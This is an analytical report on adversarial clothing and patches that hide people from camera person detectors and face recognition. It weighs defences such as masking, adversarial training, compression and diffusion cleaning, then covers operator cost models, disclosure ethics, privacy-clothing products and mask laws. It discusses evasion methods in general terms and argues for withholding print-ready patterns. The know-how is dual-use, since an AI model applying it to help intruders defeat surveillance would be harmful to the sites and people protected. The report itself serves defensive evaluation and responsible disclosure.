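A non-adaptive test uses an attack designed for the undefended detector. Such tests are easy to run because researchers can reuse old patches and footage, but they measure only whether the defence disrupts attacks that weren't designed to beat it. In the table above, the detector with adversarial training missed 5% of images in the non-adaptive test (first column), but 77% against an outfit designed to defeat it. Similarly, feature clipping kept an AP above 60% against non-adaptive patches of every size tested, but failed against an adaptive patch of one of those sizes.

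The adaptive figure can be too pessimistic, because an intruder may not know which defence a site uses. But the last column suggests that keeping the defence secret offers little protection. The attackers designed that outfit without using seven of the nine defences, and those seven still missed the wearer in 70% to 96% of images. The attackers did know the underlying detector, so a site that also kept its detector secret might do better.

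Some of the same researchers have since tested a more promising combination. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, split the picture into several levels of coarse and fine detail, blur regions where the detail at any level is unusually strong, and pass the result to an adversarially trained detector. The combination makes attacks harder because strong patterns trigger the blurring, and faint ones have little effect on a detector trained to resist faint changes.

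They tested Faster R-CNN in simulation against adaptive attacks of four kinds. The table gives AP in per cent, and its compression rows use FD-JPEG, a version of JPEG adapted to protect neural networks:

| Defence | No attack | Held patch | Patch on a T-shirt | All-over print | Camouflage-style print |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.0 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Compression | 90.3 | 30.8 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
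| Masking | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Compression and adversarial training | 89.9 | 52.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 39.2 |
| Masking and adversarial training | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

The combination did much better than either part alone on three of the four attacks, without reducing performance on clean pictures. But adversarial clothing still lowered its performance by 26 to 41 points. The benefit was smaller on other detectors. On FCOS, AP under the camouflage attack was only 32%.

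In a physical test, the combination scored 100% on each of two garments, but the test was non-adaptive because it used existing recordings of clothes designed to fool the undefended detector. Adversarial training alone scored 99% and 100% on the same footage. Relying on a single garment to test a defence is risky, since LGS scored 0.4% on one and 98.8% on the other.

Even an adaptive test can be too weak. Zhang and colleagues tried three strategies against their masking method on its own. Two left AP at about 72%, while the third cut it to 59%. Stopping after two would have overstated the method's AP by 13 points, and a fourth strategy might lower it further. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke 13 published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated,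 because each needs careful tuning to the defence.

Retraining a detector on each new attack still leaves it vulnerable to later ones. Bayer and colleagues alternated between designing patches for a YOLOv10 person detector and retraining the detector on them. Average precision (AP) on clean pictures barely changed, going from 0.59 to 0.58. When they retrained on only the latest patch, the simplest version, patches still lowered AP by an average of 0.10 compared with plain grey squares of the same size. Only about half the people in the test pictures carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Training on several patches, including all the earlier ones, worked better, but Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone is not enough.

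### Compression and other cleaning

Compressing a picture before analysis is inexpensive and every site already has a codec, but it is likely to work less well against adversarial clothing than against digital attacks. Compression removes fine detail, so it can erase the faint pixel noise that many laboratory attacks add to digital files. A printed garment has to work at a distance and on moving fabric, so its designers favour larger blocks of colour, which compression mostly preserves.

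The table above supports this. Compression lowered AP by about 6 points on clean pictures, and the detector performed worse with it in seven of the eight comparisons with attacks. It also made the detector 25% slower. It helped little even against attackers who had not planned for it. AP stayed at 0.2% on one set of physical recordings and rose from 6% to 19% on the other.

Attackers can easily allow for compression. JPEG's rounding hides how small changes to a picture affect the detector's output, which attackers normally calculate. But *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that compression alters clean pictures so little that attackers can do the calculation as if it were absent. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested AI agents on web-shop pages, accuracy with JPEG cleaning was 40.0% under an attack that ignored the cleaning and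 8.3% under one that allowed for it. Those attacks altered digital images, so the figures don't apply to clothing, but attackers designing clothing can also allow for compression.

Diffusion-based cleaning makes larger changes. The software adds random noise to the picture, then removes it with a generative model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The adversarial pattern should disappear along with the noise. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to activity recognition. It cleans frames together so that movement stays consistent, and takes a vote among results from several stages of cleaning.

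They attacked clips by adding faint noise to every pixel. The table gives the percentage of 101 clips that one recogniser classified correctly. All 101 were clips that it got right without an attack or a defence:

| Cleaning | No attack | Attack ignores the cleaning | Attack allows for the cleaning | Attack also averages over random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 99 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Shuffling frames | 95 | 84 | 13 | 6 |
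| DiffPure (earlier diffusion method) | 94 | 88 | 72 | 40 |
| VideoPure | 96 | 94 | 100 | 97 |

Shuffling frames looks effective only when the attacker doesn't allow for it. VideoPure's result is questionable because its accuracy rose when the attacker knew more. An informed attacker could always use the uninformed attack, so a proper adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, recommends verifying that adaptive attacks beat all others and that larger changes to the picture succeed more often.

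VideoPure fails both checks. Making the noise four times as strong lowered accuracy from 94% to 73% under the uninformed attack, but accuracy stayed at 100% under the adaptive attack. This is most likely because VideoPure disrupted the method used to compute the adaptive attack, which a better method might overcome. A stronger set of attacks did reduce accuracy to 73% on a sample of 30 clips.

Earlier diffusion methods have a similar history. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced DiffPure, reported much better results against standard attacks than against adaptive ones. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later evaluations that found DiffPure's robustness had been overestimated. In *TARO* (2026), an adaptive attack reduced two standard versions to 0% accuracy on small images, although some newer variants were considerably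 more robust.

Diffusion is also slow. In Jiang and colleagues' timing test on a graphics card, VideoPure took 8.5 seconds and DiffPure 37.8. They tested against faint noise added to every pixel of a video, which a wearer can't do, so their results are a poor guide to clothing. The closest evidence is from Zheng's benchmark, where DIFFender, a diffusion-based defence against patches, reached an average AP of 56%, 20 points below NutNet. Zheng and colleagues found it less vulnerable to adaptive attacks and attributed this to its randomness. VideoPure's example gives buyers reason to ask whether the randomness stops attacks or only makes them harder to test. On present evidence, neither compression nor diffusion is a sensible defence against adversarial clothing for a live camera.

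### Measures outside the detector

**Tracking over time** helps because adversarial clothing often fails in at least one frame. Even with the strongest outfit Zhou and colleagues tested, the detector found the wearer at least once in 29 of 48 clips. A tracker that starts from one detection and follows the person through the frames the detector misses could therefore have caught the wearer within a few seconds in about 60% of clips. Zhou and colleagues designed the outfit to work over whole sequences, so a less specialised garment might hide its wearer less well.

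Raising an alarm on every single detection can produce many false alarms. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces about 2.6 million frames a day. If one frame in 10,000 contained a false box, and each raised an alarm, staff would face about 260 false alarms a day. Requiring several detections within a few seconds would reduce that number, but by less than if the errors were independent, because a coat on a hook can cause false boxes in frame after frame.

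**Several cameras** make the attacker's task harder, as Nguyen and colleagues argue. Their argument comes without measurements, but the clothing tests give it some support. From the front, the outfit for three versions succeeded in more than 80% of images against every defence. Most defences did best from the side, where less of the pattern was visible. In Zheng's physical test of patches, defended detectors scored 30% to 50% lower when the patch roughly faced the camera. A second camera should therefore view the same spot at about a right angle to the first, since two cameras side by side would probably fail together.

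**A second detector** helps only if the attacker did not design the outfit to fool it too. If two detectors miss the wearer in shares a and b of images, both miss the wearer in a share between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. The undefended and adversarially trained versions missed 96.1% and 5.5% for the outfit designed for the undefended detector, so both would miss between 1.6% and 5.5%. They missed 96.1% and 64.8% for the outfit designed for three versions, so both would miss between 61% and 65%. In that case, adding the undefended detector to the adversarially trained one gains almost nothing. Two products with different architectures and training data might share fewer weaknesses, though Zhou's outfit also worked in most frames against four detectors that its designers had not targeted.

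**Thermal and depth sensors** record body heat and shape, which a printed pattern doesn't directly change. But attackers have adapted to these sensors. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists a 2021 attack on person detectors that used small bulbs and a 2022 one that used infrared clothing, and Nguyen and colleagues review attacks on laser depth sensors. A thermal camera is therefore most useful alongside an ordinary one, because an attacker then needs clothing that defeats both. This works only if the system raises an alarm when either sensor finds a person, because if both must agree, an attacker needs to defeat only one.

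**Human review** is promising because a guard can easily see a person in a boldly patterned shirt. But a missed person raises no alarm, so something else has to prompt the guard to look. A guard who checks a random 5% of recordings would see about one missed visit in 20. A door contact or simple motion sensor can prompt a check without recognising anyone, though animals and moving branches will set off some motion sensors. Masking software could also send suspicious regions to a guard instead of silently blurring them. SAC's trouble with harmless patterns suggests that this could produce many false alarms. None of the clothing tests above included a human reviewer, so a site would have to measure the workload itself.

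### Deciding what to use

The right defence depends on what errors cost. Suppose a site expects a visits a year by intruders in adversarial clothing and o visits by intruders in ordinary clothing. A defence lowers the share of adversarial visits that it misses from m₀ to m₁ but may raise the share of ordinary ones from n₀ to n₁. If a missed visit costs M, and the defence adds f false alarms a year at a cost of F each and K in running costs, then:

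yearly benefit = a × (m₀ − m₁) × M − o × (n₁ − n₀) × M − f × F − K

A hypothetical depot loses $50,000 each time it misses an intruder. It expects five ordinary intruders a year and one in adversarial clothing every ten years. A defence that cuts the miss rate for adversarial clothing from 90% to 60% saves 0.1 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $1,500 a year. But if it also misses one more ordinary intruder in 100, that costs 5 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $2,500 a year, and one extra false alarm a week at $20 adds $1,040. The depot would then be better off without the defence. Before running costs, the defence would break even at about one intruder in adversarial clothing every four years.

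These numbers are invented, but they show why a small loss on ordinary people can outweigh a large gain against a rare attack. An operator can work through the decision as follows:

1. **Estimate the costs.** Where a miss costs little, as when a shop counts its visitors, no special defence is likely to be worth buying. Where a single miss would be unacceptable, the detector should not be the only safeguard, and a locked door or a guard may be a better use of the money.
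2. **Measure the present system** with the clothing test described earlier. If the alarm already goes off often enough, stop there.
3. **Try measures outside the detector,** starting with those that cost least at the site, such as a different alarm rule, a repositioned camera or a door contact. Count the extra false alarms over several ordinary weeks.
4. **Compare detectors before adding defences.** In Zhang's tests, a newer detector, RF-DETR, had an AP of 73% against a held patch with no defence at all, while Faster R-CNN had 37%. If misses are still too expensive, try an adversarially trained version, then add masking. Zhang's full method ran 2.5 times slower than the plain detector, so check that the hardware can keep up.
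5. **Test on ordinary people,** including some in busy patterns, to find the increase in ordinary misses. A drop in AP can't stand in for this, because it mixes misses with false boxes.
6. **Pay for an adaptive test** by people who did not build the defence, with access to the complete system and a fixed budget. As *Keep It Real* (2025) points out, defences that haven't faced strong, tailored attacks often overstate their robustness. Put the worst result into the formula as m₁, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

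## Deciding what to publish about evasion and who may use it

An adaptive test gives the operator a measured miss rate, but it also produces a working attack. A vendor can use that attack to repair the product, a protester can use it to avoid tracking, and an intruder can use it at the next site that runs the same software. Researchers can't choose who reads a published result, only what it contains. They have good reason to publish error rates and test conditions promptly, since these mostly help people who run, buy or judge the systems, and to hold back print-ready patterns, which mostly help people who want to wear them. Holding back works better against some attacks than others.

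### Impersonation and declining to be identified

Someone who wears a mask to get into another person's bank account harms that person. Bank customers have usually asked for the service, know they are being checked and may have another way to prove their identity. People in a street haven't agreed to be checked. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) point out in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* that people filmed in public places can't prevent it and may not know that face recognition is running.

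People have good reasons to want to avoid recognition. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) notes that recognition systems already track dissidents and identify protesters. Even rare mistakes matter too. Petrelli and colleagues cite a British police study from 2022 that estimated a false-positive rate of 0.017% for a watchlist of 10,000 people. At that rate, cameras scanning a march of 100,000 people would wrongly flag about 17 of them.

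But some evasion is wrongful. Ngan and colleagues count as evasion a second enrolment under a different name, which could let one person claim a benefit twice. An intruder who hides from a person detector is also evading recognition. The wrong in these cases is the fraud or the trespass, and the same covering might harm nobody if worn in a public square.

Evasion can also harm someone uninvolved. In Petrelli's tests, disguises made the software identify the wrong person substantially more often. Someone could then come under suspicion because the software placed them somewhere they had never been.

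### What testers have disclosed

The argument for open publication is that nobody can repair or avoid a weakness they don't know about. An early paper on fooling face recognition, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems*, makes this argument about systems that security or safety depends on. Publishing code and data also lets other researchers repeat a test and find its mistakes. Zheng and colleagues, for example, released the patches and code from their comparison of defences.

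NIST took a more cautious approach in its 2023 test of spoof detectors. Ngan and colleagues first intended to name none of the nine attack types, because they wanted developers to build software that worked against unknown attacks instead of tuning it to the test. Although all the attacks were already documented in public, withholding their names protected the value of the test. After seeing the results, NIST named the types that several developers could detect well. For the others, it published error rates without describing the attacks.

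This rule is sensible, but it protects users of the best products more than users of ordinary ones. For example, NIST named silicone masks even though the tenth-best algorithm at detecting evasion missed 68% of them. A researcher who follows the rule should check which products operators use as well as what the leading developers can do.

NIST named the developers and withheld some of the attacks, whereas the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) described the classes of attack and replaced product names with aliases. Knowing both the product and the attack it fails on would help an attacker choose a target. Withholding either also limits buyers, who can't tell from NIST's results which attack a product fails on or from DHS's results which product fails. DHS plans to name products in its third Rally, so how precisely it describes the attacks will matter more.

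Some academic groups share material only on request. The Swiss research institute Idiap, for instance, distributes recordings of face-spoofing attacks to researchers who sign a licence. This discourages casual copying and leaves a record of who has the data. It can also exclude capable people without a university post, including those who test surveillance systems on behalf of the public.

Full restriction is easiest to defend for a method of impersonating customers that works on a bank's current product, because publishing the details would expose people who had no say in the bank's choice of software. But a vendor can also use confidentiality to hide a bad product, leaving buyers with only its marketing to go on. Restriction should therefore cover only the method, so that buyers can still learn that the product failed.

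Any delay in publication needs an end date. Software security researchers often give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Adversarial clothing has no complete fix yet, and installed cameras may run old software for years, so a promise to wait until every system is safe could keep the findings secret permanently.

### Whether secrecy slows attackers

Keeping research papers secret probably does very little to prevent simple evasion, because people can devise disguises without them. Petrelli and colleagues asked designers how they would avoid recognition, without using any knowledge of how the software worked. The designers produced 120 ideas and tried 50 of them in a laboratory, where 19 succeeded. The researchers say that people could make such disguises with minimal do-it-yourself skills. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* likewise reports that people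 can disguise themselves from face recognition without special clothing.

Secrecy should protect better against attacks that take expertise to design. Petrelli and colleagues note that computing a pattern to impersonate a particular person requires substantial technical knowledge. Publishing a ready-made file with printing instructions would remove much of that work. Secrecy still gives only partial protection, because a skilled attacker can start from freely available software, and an attacker who uses a photograph of the victim doesn't need to compute anything.

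The same is true of clothing that hides people from detectors. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes an artist who developed a shirt by repeatedly testing designs against an open-source detector. Withholding one more paper would not have stopped him, but it might stop a burglar who has no interest in machine learning and would simply download a finished pattern.

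Recorded crimes are a limited guide to the danger, because the best-known cases involve other methods. In 2023, Hong Kong police said that fraudsters with stolen identity cards had used deepfakes at least 20 times to trick face recognition. In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people who had animated photographs to pass a tax service's face check and issue false invoices. Both cases involved digital fakes, so they are poor evidence about masks or clothing. In 2010, a young man flew from Hong Kong to Vancouver wearing a silicone mask of an elderly man, but he deceived airline staff rather than an automated check.

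None of these cases involved adversarial clothing. That isn't very reassuring, because successful evasion is unlikely to be reported. If a detector misses an intruder, it raises no alarm, and investigators who later find the footage may blame poor lighting or a badly placed camera. A bank is more likely to discover impersonation, since the real customer eventually notices the missing money.

### Whether publication has improved defences

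Within months of NIST's first report on masks in 2020, newer face matchers made fewer errors on masked faces. The pandemic gave developers a strong reason to improve anyway, so the report doesn't explain all of the improvement. But it gave them a common target by publishing error rates for masks that anyone could already buy.

Sharing attack patterns helps less consistently. The tests by Zheng and Bayer showed that retraining on known patches helps some defences far more than others, and that a retrained detector can still be vulnerable to new patches.

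Published attacks have been most clearly useful for exposing defences that don't work. The outfit described earlier beat nine defences, and Tramèr and colleagues did much the same for 13 others. Buyers need to know about such failures, but they can act on them without a copy of the pattern, as long as independent testers can get one and confirm the result.

### Clothing sold for privacy

The market for privacy clothing grew visibly in 2026. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post, describes a crowdfunding campaign for clothes printed with adversarial patterns. The campaign had a goal of $5,000 and, with a day left, had raised $194,103 from 1,138 people, about $171 each. The designer had presented the research at Black Hat and DEF CON, two security conferences, and claimed more than 31 million tests against 11 detection systems.

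That is a lot of testing, but the number doesn't measure how the clothes perform on a moving person. A buyer would need results from a physical test with several wearers and a control garment to judge that.

Koebler's demonstration at least used a physical shirt. A camera drew a box around him, which disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away, so the shirt probably caused the change. But holding a shirt up to a camera is an easier test than wearing it while walking past, and a plain shirt held the same way would have been a useful control.

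The artist made the shirt in response to police cameras outside a Berlin subway stop, but said he could not promise it worked on them because the police had not disclosed which software they used. He plans a new pattern for each new version of the detector he tests against. Someone wearing an older shirt would have no easy way of knowing that the cameras' software had changed.

In an informal test for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a reviewer walked past an off-the-shelf security camera in several products. The garments prevented detection, but a pair of glasses did not, though it did interfere with face recognition on a phone. One reviewer and one camera can't establish a success rate, but the test shows why a claim to "beat facial recognition" is too vague, since hiding from a person detector and preventing a face match are different tasks.

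Clothing sellers and face recognition vendors can therefore contradict each other without either being wrong. Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* reports that one designer claimed to make wearers invisible to face recognition, while a vendor said its system worked anyway. A shirt may prevent a detector from finding the body but leave the face readable. Buyers should treat body detection and face recognition as separate problems, as the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* (2026) does in its interview with the designer of the crowdfunded clothes.

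Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater" and that people will mistakenly rely on it. He argues that nobody should trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may fail after a software update. An expert he quotes agrees that the products are untested but values them as a visible sign of resistance. That is a fair reason to buy one, as long as the buyer doesn't also expect it to prevent recognition.

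A protester also needs a garment to work against more cameras than an intruder does. Zhou's strongest outfit hid its wearer from start to finish in about 40% of short clips. If a protester passed five cameras, each with an independent 40% chance of missing them, the chance of avoiding all five would be 0.4^5, or about 1%. An intruder who had to pass only one camera would have a 40% chance. In practice the cameras' misses would be related, so the protester's chance could be higher, but the imbalance weakens the privacy argument for publishing reusable patterns.

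Stored footage is another problem because an operator can analyse it again with better software. Petrelli and colleagues filmed 39 people walking towards a camera at a gate, with and without disguises, then ran newer models on the same recordings about a year after the first test. The share of people identified across all the disguises rose from about 58% to 84%, using the best result for each disguise and ethnic group. Picking the best results afterwards inflates both figures, but the improvement is large.

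The disguises still gave some protection. When Petrelli and colleagues added 3,000 strangers to the database, one of the leading models identified about 95% of people without disguises and 62% with them. They tested only open-source models. Only eight participants were Black and nine brown, so differences between ethnic groups are very uncertain. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* warns that adversarial research without representative participants can cause real harm. With privacy clothing, the people harmed would be wearers who trusted results from tests on people unlike them.

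### Face coverings and surveillance in law

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* tightened the rules on masks at protests in England and Wales. Under the government's 2025 bill, police could designate an area around a protest where they expected offences. Wearing something that concealed one's identity there would be a crime, with defences for health, religious observance and work. Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police authorised powers under section 158 of the Act for events on 25 October.

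Such powers can affect people on every side of a dispute. AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests* describes a ban that covered both an anti-immigration rally and the counter-demonstration. The debate also extends beyond protests. Eichler (2026) reports in *Nottingham cracks down on anti-social face coverings* that the city planned powers against the intimidating use of face coverings.

Supporters of these measures can argue that masks help violent people escape responsibility and frighten others. Human Rights Watch's *New UK Law Includes Stifling New Protest Measures* (2026) opposes the measures. A peaceful protester may have good reason to fear an employer, a violent relative or a foreign government. Face recognition intensifies the dispute because police can now compare an uncovered face with a large database, whereas before an officer had to know the person.

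France has a broader ban. Its law of 11 October 2010 forbids clothing intended to hide the face in public spaces, with a fine of up to €150. The law makes exceptions for health, work, sport, and festive or artistic events, but has no general exception for religious dress. The penal code separately makes it an offence to deliberately hide one's face without a legitimate reason at or near a demonstration where disorder occurs or is likely. The maximum penalty is a year in prison and a €15,000 fine.

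The European Union's AI Act also applies in France. Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with narrow exceptions. These include searching for victims of abduction or trafficking, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

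The UK has no equivalent statute. Police rely on common-law powers, within limits set by data-protection, equality and human-rights law. In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog. Until these take effect, England has no specific statute on facial recognition cameras, although it has a new statutory power against the masks that many protesters wear to avoid them.

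These laws fit adversarial clothing poorly. A printed shirt leaves the face uncovered, so the French ban on hiding the face would not ordinarily apply. An English court might have to decide whether a garment conceals someone's identity if an officer can see their face but a detector can't find their body. The AI Act has a similar gap for surveillance. It restricts systems that identify individuals, but the Berlin cameras, as Koebler describes them, detect people and objects. A camera that detects someone lying on the ground can bring the police without identifying them.

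### A disclosure checklist

A researcher who has found a way past one of these systems can follow these steps. The order matters because a preprint or conference video is hard to withdraw.

1. **Identify the worst likely use.** Decide whether the finding enables impersonation, evasion or both, and who would be harmed. An attack on a bank's identity check calls for more caution than evidence that scarves confuse a shop's visitor counter.
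2. **Work out what secrecy would achieve.** If people can do the same thing with ordinary objects, tell operators and publish the general result quickly. If the attack depends on a computed pattern or unusual skill, hold back the parts that supply the skill.
3. **Notify the vendor and the affected operators privately.** Vendors may be slow to warn their customers. Include the product version, thresholds, test conditions and enough footage to reproduce the failure. For an open-source detector, contact its maintainers and any large operators known to use it.
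4. **Agree on a publication date.** Allow more time if a repair is making progress. If no repair exists, give operators time to add a second camera, a door contact or a human check, then publish the result by class of attack.
5. **Publish the evidence that readers need to judge the risk.** Report the number of wearers and recordings, the results with a control, both kinds of error, and any defences that helped or failed. State where the attack stopped working, so that nobody buys a garment on the strength of its best result.
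6. **Withhold reusable patterns and the settings used to make them.** Keep product-specific results private until the vendor has repaired the product and someone independent has confirmed it. Check photographs, videos and supplementary files too, since a sharp picture of a garment may be enough to copy it.
7. **Share the withheld material with qualified testers.** Use a written agreement that limits copying but allows them to publish critical findings. A vendor should not be able to decide alone who may check its product.
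8. **Review the decision on a fixed date.** NIST's rule is a reasonable starting point for naming an attack, with the added check that systems in actual use can detect it. A full pattern should stay private for longer, because sites that haven't updated their software will still be exposed.
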